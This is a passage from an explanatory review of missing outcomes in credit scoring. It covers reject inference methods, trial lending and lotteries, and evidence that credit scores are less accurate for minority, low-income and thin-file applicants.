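Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy people, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. In the past, lenders approved all of them in group A but only those above 50 in group B. The developer, who sees only these borrowers, wants to approve 80 percent of the creditworthy people in each group. In group A, the developer can do this by approving scores above 20. In group B, the developer sees 50 people with scores from 51 to 100, so approving 80 percent of them requires a cutoff of 60. When the lender applies the two cutoffs to everyone, it approves 80 creditworthy people in group A and only 40 in group B.

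The correction therefore still holds the same group to a higher standard. Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap *residual unfairness* and its cause *disparate benefit of the doubt*. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, they showed that this unfairness can arise even when a score measures true risk correctly. Cutoffs adjusted to approve the same share of creditworthy borrowers in each group, anywhere from 58 to 95 percent, were still unfair to the disadvantaged group when applied to all applicants.

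The proof covers cases in which past lenders were harsher toward the disadvantaged group. If lenders were equally strict with both groups, the correction might work, and if they were more lenient with the disadvantaged group, the error could favor that group. A developer with only the borrowers' records can't tell which of these happened.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examines the effect of testing models on borrowers, using 7,414 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people new to the bank. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7 percent of the applications but 19.7 percent of the loans, so about 41 percent of them received a loan, compared with 46 percent of other applicants.

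The bank had no outcomes for applications that did not lead to loans, so Coston and colleagues used patterns from the real data to simulate loan decisions and defaults for all applicants. They then tested several models on all applicants and again on the simulated borrowers alone. Testing only on borrowers understated the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions for every method, and it overstated the AUC of models trained only on borrowers. The simulation assumed that borrowers and other applicants with the same details had the same risk, so the errors could be larger with real data.

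Much of the research on fair lending can't detect these problems because of the data it uses. In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Giang, Doan and colleagues (2024) compared fairness-aware methods with ordinary models on five public datasets. One of the largest covers 30,000 people in Taiwan who already had credit cards. Another covers 690 card applications and records whether the lender approved each one, so a model trained on it learns to imitate the lender's decisions. Giang and colleagues found that the fairness-aware methods balanced fairness and accuracy better, but this finding applies only to the kinds of people in those datasets.

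The FinRegLab study of bank-account data has a similar limitation, since Zhao and Cochran kept only people with both a loan and a score. The problem also occurs outside lending. Fawkes and colleagues found that 85 percent of the realistic datasets commonly used in fairness research recorded only a selected part of the relevant population.

### How a refusal prevents the history that would allow approval

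A lender's decisions also affect the data it will have later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes lending with a simple rule in which a score rises when a borrower repays, falls after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. Under this rule, only people who receive loans can improve their chances for the next one. In practice, a refused applicant's score can fall slightly, because some scoring models treat the lender's credit inquiry as a sign of risk.

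*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies what happens when a lender repeatedly retrains its model on the people it approved. In one simulation, a group made up 15 percent of the population, but the first training data included no members of the group who would repay. The model refused everyone in the group. Because the lender then collected no repayment outcomes from them, each new version of the model refused them again.

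The lender would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because on the data it collected, its model had an AUC of 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started with representative data. On the whole population, the lender's model had an AUC of only 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other model.

A temporary decision can have the same effect. In another of their simulations, the lender changed its approval cutoff once, at the start, and every later model rejected everyone in the group. A real lender might do something similar in a recession, then return to its usual cutoff without realizing that it no longer has any data on some of its former customers.

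These simulations have a single lender, whereas Americans can apply to many. If one lender approves Tomasz and reports his payments, the others can see his record. Student loans and parents' credit cards also help young people start a record without having to persuade a lender to accept the risk. The CFPB's figures by age suggest that, for most people, refusal delays a credit history but doesn't prevent it. The simulations apply better to people whom nearly all lenders refuse for the same reason.

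Rules that many lenders share, which Brevoort and colleagues call *credit overlays*, can create such a group even among people who have scores. One of them, the mortgage lenders' three-tradeline rule, excludes everyone with a thin file. In 2010, about 8 million people with scores had thin files.

Among people with few accounts whose outcomes were known, only 6.3 percent had become delinquent, about half the rate for people with more accounts. The rule may still be justified, because a person with one credit card has fewer payments to miss than someone with ten accounts, and paying a small card bill is different from paying a mortgage. But as long as lenders apply the rule, few people with thin files will get mortgages, so lenders will have little evidence about whether these people would repay one.

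## Whether statistics or trial lending can supply the missing outcomes

A lender can try to fill in the missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, or by lending to some of them and waiting for the results. Estimating, called reject inference, costs very little and lenders have done it for decades, but researchers still disagree about whether it works. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can moderately improve a model.

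### What accepted loans can settle

The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* received 9,780 applications for consumer loans and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted, or 4.2 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would have been 1.7 percent if all 5,780 had repaid and 60.8 percent if all 5,780 had defaulted.

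| Assumption about the 5,780 refused applicants | Defaults among them | Default rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All would have repaid | 0 | 1.7% |
| Same default rate as accepted applicants | 244 | 4.2% |
| Twice the odds of default | 469 | 6.5% |
| Ten times the odds of default | 1,769 | 19.8% |
| All would have defaulted | 5,780 | 60.8% |

The rows for twice and ten times the odds use a limit adapted from Mansouri, who restricts how far the odds of default can differ between people with and without a known outcome. Mansouri applies the limit to people with the same predictors, whereas the table applies it crudely to refused applicants as a whole. Such a limit narrows the range a great deal, but the right limit can't be determined from the bank's records.

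The full range is 59 percentage points wide because the bank refused 59 percent of applicants. For new applicants, the default rate could lie anywhere in a range of more than 93 points, because the bank accepted only 6.5 percent of them, compared with 63.4 percent of its existing customers.

Hand and Henley argued in 1993 that refused applicants' characteristics can't help without further assumptions. For example, two hypothetical banks could receive the same application forms, accept the same people and record the same 169 defaults, even though 5 percent of the refused applicants would have defaulted at one bank and 50 percent at the other. Because the banks hold identical data, any method of reject inference that uses only those data gives both the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one.

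### Four methods and their assumptions

Suppose 200 people apply for a loan. Of these, 100 have held the same job for years and 100 have just started a new one. The lender accepts 80 of the people with long-held jobs, and eight of them default. It also accepts 20 of the people with new jobs, and six of them default. The default rate among accepted applicants is 14 percent.

*Reweighting* makes the accepted applicants resemble everyone who applied. Each accepted person with an old job counts as 1.25 people, because 80 represent 100, and each accepted person with a new job counts as five. The weighted number of defaults is 10 plus 30, which gives a default rate of 20 percent. The method assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that accepted and refused people with the same kind of job would default at the same rate. It also needs some accepted people of every kind. At the German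 bank, the most heavily weighted borrower represented 307 applicants, and the 4,000 accepted loans provided only as much information as about 340 equally weighted loans.

A developer can instead *assign outcomes* to the refused applicants. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters. In hard cutoff augmentation, the developer scores them with a model trained on accepted applicants and labels everyone above a chosen level of risk as a defaulter. Parceling divides them into bands of predicted risk and labels a randomly chosen share of each band as defaulters. In the example, 30 percent of the 80 refused people with new jobs, or 24, would be labeled defaulters. A lender that thinks refused applicants are twice as risky as accepted ones with the same score could label 48 instead. Parceling can therefore work even when outcomes are not missing at random, but only if the lender guesses the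 adjustment correctly.

A model can't learn anything about repayment from its own predictions. If the developer gives each refused applicant the fractional outcome that a logistic regression predicts, such as 0.3 of a default, and then refits the same regression on everyone, the weights stay exactly the same.

*Selection models* of the kind introduced by the economist James Heckman in 1979 try to estimate what the lender knew and didn't record. They use two equations:

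approve if *a·x* + *u* > 0

default if *b·x* + *v* > 0

Here *x* is the recorded information, *a* and *b* are weights, and *u* and *v* stand for everything unrecorded that affects the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment. In the two-step version, the developer first models approval, then adds a term to the default model that measures how unexpected each approval was. If borrowers with unexpected approvals repay better than their records predict, the loan officers probably saw something good about them, and applicants with similar records who were refused are probably riskier. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes this as a problem of a missing variable that connects acceptance with repayment.

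The usual versions assume that *u* and *v* follow a normal distribution, and are much more dependable when some recorded fact affects approval but not repayment, such as which loan officer happened to open the file. A lender that automates its decisions may have no such fact.

*Self-learning* assigns outcomes only to refused applicants about whom a model is confident, then retrains the model and repeats the process. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adapted this general technique to lending, and Kozodoi and colleagues developed it further in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Their procedure has five steps:

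1. Remove the refused applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. Score a random sample of the rest with a simple logistic regression trained on accepted applicants.
3. Label only those with the highest and lowest predicted risk, marking more of them as bad than good.
4. Add these people to the training data and fit a more flexible model to decide on new applications.
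5. Repeat until the flexible model stops improving.

The procedure assumes that the simple model's most confident predictions hold for refused applicants who are moderately like the accepted ones. Kozodoi and colleagues don't try to remove all the bias. They found that labeling every refused applicant introduced so many errors that the final model got worse.

### Tests in which the outcomes were known

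To test these methods properly, researchers need repayment data on people whom a lender would normally refuse, and such data are rare. In a 2004 paper, Crook and Banasik tested whether reject inference really improves credit scoring. Kozodoi and colleagues report that, in this test, reweighting helped less as the lender accepted a larger share of applicants. Lenders that accept few applicants have the most to gain because they have the most missing outcomes to infer, but they also have the fewest known outcomes to work with.

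Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66 percent went at least three months overdue, compared with 39 percent of the loans it approved as usual. The researchers trained models on the usual loans, with and without reject inference, and tested them on the randomly approved ones.

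| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step selection model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

(The last column averages over approval rates between 20 and 40 percent.)

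Labeling every refused applicant as a defaulter did serious harm. Most other methods made hardly any difference, and self-learning avoided fewer than two bad loans per 100 approved. The researchers estimate that this is worth about $3 on a $375 loan if the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. The developers of the self-learning method also ran the test, and three of the five worked at Monedo at the time. Monedo had 2,409 facts about each applicant, far more than a credit record would supply for someone like Tomasz.

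Monedo's approval process was fully automated, which may have put the selection model at a disadvantage. In simulations where staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions for reasons not recorded in the data, the selection model did better than self-learning.

Refused applicants were more useful for checking a model than for training one. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. They then added refused applicants to the test. They assigned each one a random outcome, using the default probability from an earlier score, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the typical error to 0.01. They estimated that the correction was worth about $29 per loan because it helps a lender choose how many applicants to approve. But they could verify the correction only because Monedo had lent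 to randomly chosen applicants.

Whether reject inference seems to help also depends on how a developer measures performance. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and a measure designed for refused applicants. A method can do well on the measure for refused applicants without improving AUC.

### The search for a fact the lender ignored

A *shadow variable* is a characteristic that predicts default but did not influence the lender's decision once the applicant's other characteristics and true creditworthiness are taken into account. It offers a way to estimate the risk of refused applicants without assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

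Suppose people who have lived at one address for many years default less often, and a bank never looks at how long applicants have lived at their address. If the bank is good at spotting future defaulters in some unrecorded way, it will still accept more long-term residents than their other characteristics would explain. The size of this surplus shows how well the bank selects, and so how risky the people it refused must be.

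The original analysis of the German bank used months at the current address as its shadow variable because the bank seemed to ignore it. In the new paper, Michael Bücker, who worked on both, finds that it also barely predicts default. Its test statistic is 0.33, and Bücker requires 10. The original analysis put a creditworthy applicant's odds of acceptance at 939 times those of an otherwise similar applicant who would default. According to Bücker, the same records are consistent with any figure from about 1.6 to 630,000. That range is also approximate, because weak shadow variables make the usual confidence levels unreliable.

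None of the bank's 12 other recorded characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit-bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but the bank had used it heavily. Bücker proves that this is to be expected, because a scorecard designed to predict default will use any characteristic that helps it do so, leaving the statistician only those that don't help. The main exception is a characteristic whose relationship to default the scorecard can't represent. For example, default might be most common at very low and very high values, while the scorecard can only add or subtract points steadily as the value rises.

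Instead of using a shadow variable, Bücker also tried assuming that, among existing customers with the same recorded characteristics, a good applicant was at most about 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Nine of the scorecard's weights had looked statistically significant when estimated from accepted loans alone. Under the new assumption, Bücker could tell with 95 percent confidence whether the characteristic raised or lowered risk for only one of the nine, the lowest class of credit-bureau rating.

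### How a failing model can look better each year

In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested reject inference for lenders that repeatedly retrain their models, using three sets of real loan data and two machine-learning methods. The models' *accuracy* (the share of predictions that are correct) rose, but their *recall* (the share of defaulters they identify) collapsed.

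An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while recall falls. In the first year, 200 of the 1,000 people in a lender's test data default. The model correctly flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 80 people who repay, so its accuracy is 84 percent (840 correct predictions) and its recall is 60 percent. A few years later, only 80 of the 1,000 people default. The model flags eight of them, along with ten people who repay, so its recall has fallen to 10 percent. Its accuracy has risen to 92 percent (918 correct predictions), mostly because there are fewer defaulters to miss.

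A manager who looked only at the rising accuracy would think the model was improving. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's earlier *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), however, accuracy fell slightly as models were retrained on approved applicants.

### Why scoring refused applicants doesn't validate a model

Some developers treat a model's predictions about refused applicants as evidence that the model works. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, built from application forms and bank statements. The data covered 611 approved applicants, 93 of whom had defaulted. The model rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and the other eight as medium risk. The researchers concluded that the original refusals were justified and that the model could be extended to applicants with little credit history.

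The test shows only that the model's ratings mostly match the original staff's judgments about which businesses looked risky. The result would have been the same if all 264 businesses would have repaid, because the model's ratings don't depend on whether they would have. Suppose the staff refused nearly every business with an unstable bank balance, and several of the few such businesses they approved later defaulted. The model would then rate the refused businesses as high risk, whether or not the staff had overestimated the danger.

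If the model had rated most refused applicants as low risk, the lender would have known that either the model or its own decisions were wrong. The model's ratings instead matched the lender's decisions, but both could still be wrong for the same reason.

### What a lottery would show

When a lender uses a lottery to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, chance alone determines whose outcomes it sees. The winners and losers are alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded, so the losers would have repaid as well on average as the winners. The lottery makes the losers' outcomes missing at random, which the lender would otherwise have to assume.

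Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and uses a model to approve 3,000 and refuse 7,000. It then lends to 140 of the refused applicants, or 2 percent, chosen at random. If 109 of the 140 default, the default rate among refused applicants is about 78 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Each of the 140 represents 50 refused applicants, so about 5,450 of the 7,000 would have defaulted if they had all received loans. If 660 of the 3,000 approved applicants also default, the rate for everyone who applied is about 61 percent. This calculation is a form of reweighting, but the lender knows the weights because it set the 2 percent selection rate.

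Such a high default rate is realistic for some lenders. If Monedo accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, as it had in the past, the results of its random loans imply that 73 to 84 percent of those it refused would have fallen seriously behind.

The cost depends on the loan. Kozodoi and colleagues use figures from the US market for small loans, which average $375 at about 17 percent interest. The lender earns about $65 from a borrower who repays and loses about $155 on one who defaults, if it recovers half of what the defaulter owes.

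| | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approvals | 3,000 | 2,340 | 660 | +$49,800 |
| Lottery among refused applicants | 140 | 31 | 109 | −$14,880 |

The lottery uses up about 30 percent of the lender's profit in that round if it approves 2 percent of refused applicants, and would use up about 75 percent if it approved 5 percent. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2 to 5 percent was enough to reveal how badly a model was deteriorating, at almost no cost. The cost may be that low for lenders whose refused applicants are only slightly too risky. If 35 percent of the lottery winners defaulted, for example, the lender would lose only about $1,700 on the 140 loans. A lender also doesn't have to repeat the lottery every round, since the results stay useful until its applicants or the economy change.

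Trial lending can harm borrowers as well as the lender. In the example, 109 people end up with a serious delinquency on their credit records, while 31 gain a record of repaying a loan. If the lender reports to a credit bureau, its competitors can see those 31 good records and offer the borrowers cheaper loans. The lender that paid for the experiment may then lose the customers it found, which gives each lender a reason to wait for another to go first.

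### Exploring more cheaply

Computer scientists call it *exploration* when a decision-maker goes against its model's advice in order to learn. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how often a lender does this and how far below the cutoff it goes. Applicants just below the cutoff are the cheapest to learn from, and they would also be the first to benefit if the lender lowered its cutoff. But the lender learns little from their loans about people far below it. A lender could also start with a very small loan, although someone who repays $100 may not repay $10,000.

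Another approach, the *upper confidence bound* method, adds a bonus to an applicant's predicted quality. The bonus is larger when the prediction is less certain because the model has data on few similar people. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested this on job applications. In one simulation, the quality of Black applicants rose steadily over a year. An ordinary model was slow to detect this because it selected so few of them, but it detected similar improvements among white and Asian applicants much sooner. The upper confidence bound model was much more likely to select applicants from groups it had less data on.

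In lending, the bonus would favor people with short or unusual credit histories, at least until the lender had seen enough of them. Chien and colleagues give people without a credit history as an example of a group that a model might refuse after every update. They add that refusing such a group isn't necessarily wrong. But without exploration, a lender can't find out whether it is.

Mansouri considers a different case, where the missing outcomes already exist and a researcher can pay to recover them. The method first recovers the outcomes that have the widest range of possible values and would most change the estimate of a model's worst errors, relative to the cost of recovering each one. In tests that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16 percent of them in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty. Recovering the same share at random removed 16 percent. This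 could help a researcher who can look up refused applicants' loans from other lenders, but a loan that nobody made usually has no outcome to recover.

### Evidence from loan officers and other debts

Lenders have occasionally run trials themselves. In South Africa, a consumer lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants it had narrowly refused, and researchers later surveyed the applicants to see how the loans had affected their lives. Like other trials near the cutoff, this one could show little about applicants the lender considered far too risky.

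Researchers can also use chance differences in how lenders treat applicants. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. In a hypothetical case, a strict examiner approves 60 of every 100 applicants and six of those borrowers default, while a lenient examiner approves 70 and nine default. Because the two examiners see similar people, the lenient examiner's ten additional borrowers account for the three additional defaults, a rate of 30 percent. This calculation assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would. It also applies only to people on whom examiners disagree, so it can't be used to estimate the default rate among applicants whom every examiner would refuse.

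The company rewarded examiners for a short-term result instead of long-run profit. Dobbie and colleagues argue that this can lead examiners to refuse people who are short of cash but would eventually be profitable customers. A model trained only on the examiners' approvals would have few such people to learn from.

Blattner and Nelson checked whether refused mortgage applicants fell behind on other debts, a method that needs no lottery or examiners. It works well for mortgages because more than 90 percent of the applicants had at least one loan product on their credit reports, and about half had a car loan. It assumes people who miss car payments would also have missed mortgage payments.

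### People with no record to extrapolate from

Every form of reject inference starts from facts about the refused applicants, and a credit bureau has none about Kayla. Reweighting can't identify the borrowers who resemble her, and self-learning would either discard everyone without a record as too different from the accepted borrowers or give them all the same label. Tomasz at least has a four-month-old card for a model to use. Ruth hasn't applied for anything, so she isn't in any lender's file of refused applicants.

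A lender can use a lottery to learn about people like Kayla, provided they apply. On the loan terms above, the lender breaks even if about 30 percent of borrowers default. Suppose it makes 400 of these loans to randomly chosen applicants without credit records. If 72 of them (18 percent) default, the lender earns about $10,000 and learns that the group's true default rate is probably between 14 and 22 percent. It could then lend profitably to the whole group on those terms. If 200 default, it loses $18,000 and learns that lending to the whole group on those terms would be unprofitable.

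Even a perfect trial would give the lender only one number for the whole group. To distinguish Kayla from the others, the lender would need to record something else about each applicant before lending, such as their bank account history.

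## Whether models are less accurate for people with short credit histories

Because Kayla has no credit record, a lender can only treat her as average for people without one. Someone with a short record has a milder version of this problem. The lender has a score for that person, but it is based on so little information that a careful lender will give it less weight and rely more on what it knows about similar people.

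### How an unreliable score pulls people toward the average

Economists treat a credit score as a *signal* with two parts: the applicant's true quality as a borrower, and *noise*, the error that comes from judging quality on limited information. If both follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate of the applicant's quality is

estimate = mean + [*V* / (*V* + *N*)] × (signal − mean)

The mean is the average quality of the applicant's group, *V* is the variance of true quality within the group, and *N* is the variance of the noise. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, called the spread below.) The fraction in brackets is the weight the lender gives the applicant's own score. It falls from near 1 toward 0 as the noise increases.

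Suppose a group has an average quality of 640 on the scale of a credit score, with a spread of 60, and an applicant from this group has a score of 700. The lender approves anyone whose estimated quality is at least 660. If the noise in the score has a spread of 30, the weight on the score is 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 0.8. The estimate is 640 + 0.8 × (700 − 640) = 688, and the lender approves the loan. If the noise has a spread of 90, the weight falls to about 0.31 and the estimate to about 658, so the lender refuses the loan even though the applicant's score is still 700.

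People in this group who score 700 on such a noisy measure have an average quality of 658, so the lender's decision to refuse them is correct by its own standard. But nearly half of them have a quality above 660, and the lender refuses them along with the rest.

Noise can also help a weak applicant. Suppose another group has an average of 680 and the same spread, and one of its members has a score of 620. With little noise, the estimate is 632 and the lender refuses the loan, but with a lot of noise the estimate rises to 662 and the lender approves it.

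| Group average | Applicant's score | Estimate with noise of 30 | Estimate with noise of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 700 | 688, approved | 658, refused |
| 680 | 620 | 632, refused | 662, approved |

In the first group, 37 percent of people have a true quality above the cutoff. The lender approves 35 percent of the group when the noise is small and 27 percent when it is large. In the second group, 63 percent are above the cutoff, and the share approved rises from 65 to 73 percent as the noise grows. More noise therefore reduces approvals when a group's average is below the cutoff and increases them when it is above. The group could be a racial or income group, or everyone whose file is as short as Tomasz's.

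### Lower accuracy among mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson measured the noise in real credit scores. They linked TransUnion's records on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and a marketing database of names and addresses. They used the names and addresses to estimate each person's race and ethnicity, and counted applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

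Credit files don't show mortgage refusals, so Blattner and Nelson inferred them. They treated a mortgage lender's inquiry as an application, and assumed a refusal if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted whether each applicant, refused or not, would fall at least 90 days behind on another debt (a credit card, car loan or home-equity line) within two years.

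The score had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7 percent lower. It therefore ranks a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the wrong order about 14 times in 100 among non-minority applicants and about 20 times in 100 among minority applicants. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, which is 9 percent lower.

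*How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), an article from Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, gives different figures for the same research. It puts the loss of accuracy at about 5 percent for minority borrowers and 10 percent for low-income ones. Those figures match the results of the research paper's mathematical model of mortgage lending, not its direct comparison of scores with outcomes.

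The mathematical model is useful because a low AUC doesn't always mean a noisy score. In one town, half the borrowers might have a 1 percent risk of default and half a 40 percent risk. In another, everyone might have a 20 percent risk. A score that matched each person's exact risk would have an AUC of about 0.80 in the first town but only 0.5 in the second, because everyone there has the same risk. Blattner and Nelson estimate that true risk varies less among minority and low-income applicants than among others, so some of the gap in AUC would remain even if the scores were equally precise.

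Blattner and Nelson separate noise from these differences in risk by using the dates on which regulators examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas just before an exam, and the extra borrowers show how risky applicants near the approval cutoff are. Borrowers near the cutoff should default much more often than the average borrower if lenders have good information, but about as often if lenders are nearly guessing. Blattner and Nelson combine this evidence with other features of the data and estimate that the spread of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants.

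### How much of the gap comes from short files

Accuracy depends heavily on how much a file contains. Among the mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. The AUC was also lower for people who had once been 90 or more days late (0.72) than for people who had never defaulted (0.82). Laura Blattner explained to Stanford HAI that a single default several years ago "may not tell much about the future".

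Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. To measure the effect of these differences, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by length, default record and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46 percent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

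This half of the gap, which people sometimes describe as the effect of thin files, also includes the effects of past defaults and of never having had a mortgage, so short histories alone must account for less than half. The nine categories are also broad. A file counted as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history, so someone with eight years of on-time payments was in the same category as Tomasz.

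The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, so a first default was harder to predict for minority and low-income applicants. In a draft from May 2021, Blattner and Nelson suggested that this was partly because some defaults never reach the bureaus. By June they had added payday-loan records from a specialist bureau to their models and found that the gap did not shrink. The June version puts more emphasis on *irreducible error*, their term for unpredictability that no data would remove. A worker whose hours change every month may miss a payment for reasons nobody could have foreseen from past behavior. Blattner and Nelson offer only suggestive evidence for this explanation and did not test other new data, such as bank-account records.

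Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap in accuracy arose from fitting one model to everyone. Such a model might suit the majority and work badly for a smaller group whose defaults follow a different pattern. Using 364,979 applicants, they trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on 219 facts from each credit file, and a simpler logit model on 35 facts. They then trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving the groups equal weight in a single model. None of this made much difference to the gap. The separate models relied on the same facts in much the same way, so training them separately added little.

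### What equally precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson used their mathematical model to estimate what would happen if lenders had equally precise scores for everyone and nothing else about the applicants changed. In the model, lenders currently approve about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than 50 percent of non-minority applicants. Equal precision would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving creditworthy minority applicants whom lenders now refuse.

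According to the paper's summary, equal precision would roughly halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups, but in the detailed results the approval gap shrinks that much only for minority applicants. The approval rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points. Better scores would help lenders identify both good borrowers they now refuse and bad risks they now approve, and for low-income applicants the two effects on approvals nearly cancel out. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the bank exams had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

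Lenders make up for some of the noise in credit scores by also looking at information such as the size of the down payment and the applicant's existing debts. When Blattner and Nelson removed this information from their model, so that lenders relied on the credit score alone, the gap between groups in mistaken refusals grew.

### Whether a better model can make up for thin files

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, argue that short credit files contain much of the information needed to predict default, but that conventional scores use it badly. They used a panel of a million households from Experian to build a model that combines a neural network with gradient boosting. It used 79 facts from each credit file to predict whether the person would be 90 or more days late on any account within two years. They trained it on data from one quarter and tested it on data from two years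 later, to imitate real use.

| AUC, 2006 to 2016 | Conventional score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model was more accurate than the conventional score for every group, and the improvement was largest for disadvantaged groups. The gap in AUC between minority and non-minority borrowers fell from about 6 points to 3, and the gap by income fell from 13 points to 5. Low-income people who went on to avoid default rose about 6 percentiles in the model's ranking. The conventional score was much less accurate for thin files than for thick ones, while the new model was almost equally accurate for both.

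Albanesi and Vamossy think the reason is that their model gives less weight to the length of a person's credit history. That length accounts for 8 percent of the variation in their model's rankings, compared with the 15 percent that scoring companies advertise for theirs. The comparison is rough because they calculated the first number with a standard statistical method and took the second from the companies' consumer websites.

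Like Blattner and Nelson, they found that conventional scores rank minority and low-income people less accurately, that these groups have more files that are hard to score, and that the same facts predict default in every group. The two teams disagree about whether a better formula could predict default more accurately from thin files. Blattner and Nelson could not easily test this, because their own machine-learning models did only about as well as the VantageScore they were studying. They showed that separate formulas don't help, but that doesn't rule out a single formula that is better for everyone.

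The new model also may not do as well for a lender choosing among applicants. Albanesi and Vamossy divide everyone with a credit record into people who fall 90 days behind and people who don't, so Ruth, who has no account to fall behind on, would count as a success. A model can do well on people like her by learning that those who owe nothing rarely become delinquent, but that is little help in predicting how they would handle a new loan. This could be one reason the amount a person owes accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the model's rankings.

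The test also includes people who are already in default. In the Experian data, 85 percent of people in default were still in default three months later, so some of the model's success comes from predicting that people who are seriously behind will stay behind. Conventional scores are meant to predict the same outcome and were evaluated with the same test, so they could benefit too.

The result also depends on the sample. Albanesi and Vamossy repeated part of their work on people whose Experian files they could match to mortgage records, the group most like the applicants Blattner and Nelson studied. In this group, the new model moved minority borrowers down about one percentile relative to others, whereas in the full sample it moved them up about one percentile. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that having a mortgage raises a conventional score more than it should, so mortgage borrowers lose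 an advantage under the new model. But the measure of race also changed, from living in a ZIP code where most residents were Black or Hispanic in the full sample to each borrower's own race in the mortgage records.

The two papers therefore conflict less than either suggests. The accuracy gap in conventional scores probably comes partly from the formulas and partly from the credit files. Measuring each part would require running the newer model on mortgage applicants, excluding those who were already in default or had no open account.

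A more accurate model may not benefit every group. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster and colleagues, compared a conventional statistical model of mortgage default with a random forest. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, the random forest predicted default more accurately for every racial group, but Black borrowers and white Hispanic borrowers became worse off relative to white and Asian borrowers. This can happen if the older model underestimated the average risk of Black and white Hispanic borrowers.

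### The same score can stand for different risks

Bakker and colleagues could directly study calibration, meaning whether scores underestimate a group's risk, because their linked data contain each person's own race and family background. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white adults and 621 for Black adults. It was 740 for people from the richest fifth of families and 630 for people from the poorest fifth. Parental income during childhood does not account for the racial gap. Black adults whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white adults whose parents were at the 25th.

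Bakker and colleagues found that, after allowing for how people got started with credit, late payments and delinquencies accounted for a further 65 percent of the gap between Black and white adults and 66 percent of the gap by parents' income.

They then took people with the same score in 2016 and looked at who had a delinquency of 90 days or more by 2020.

| People with a score of 650 in 2016 | Delinquent by 2020 (%) |
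|---|---|
| Black | 61 |
| Hispanic | 52 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51 |
| White | 47 |
| Asian | 39 |
| From the poorest fifth of families | 54 |
| From the richest fifth of families | 43 |

The score is therefore not calibrated across racial or family income groups. The percentages are high partly because they cover four years, twice the period VantageScore 4.0 is meant to predict, and apparently because they count unpaid household bills as well as loans. So some of the gap could come from phone and electricity bills, which a lender may care about less than loan payments.

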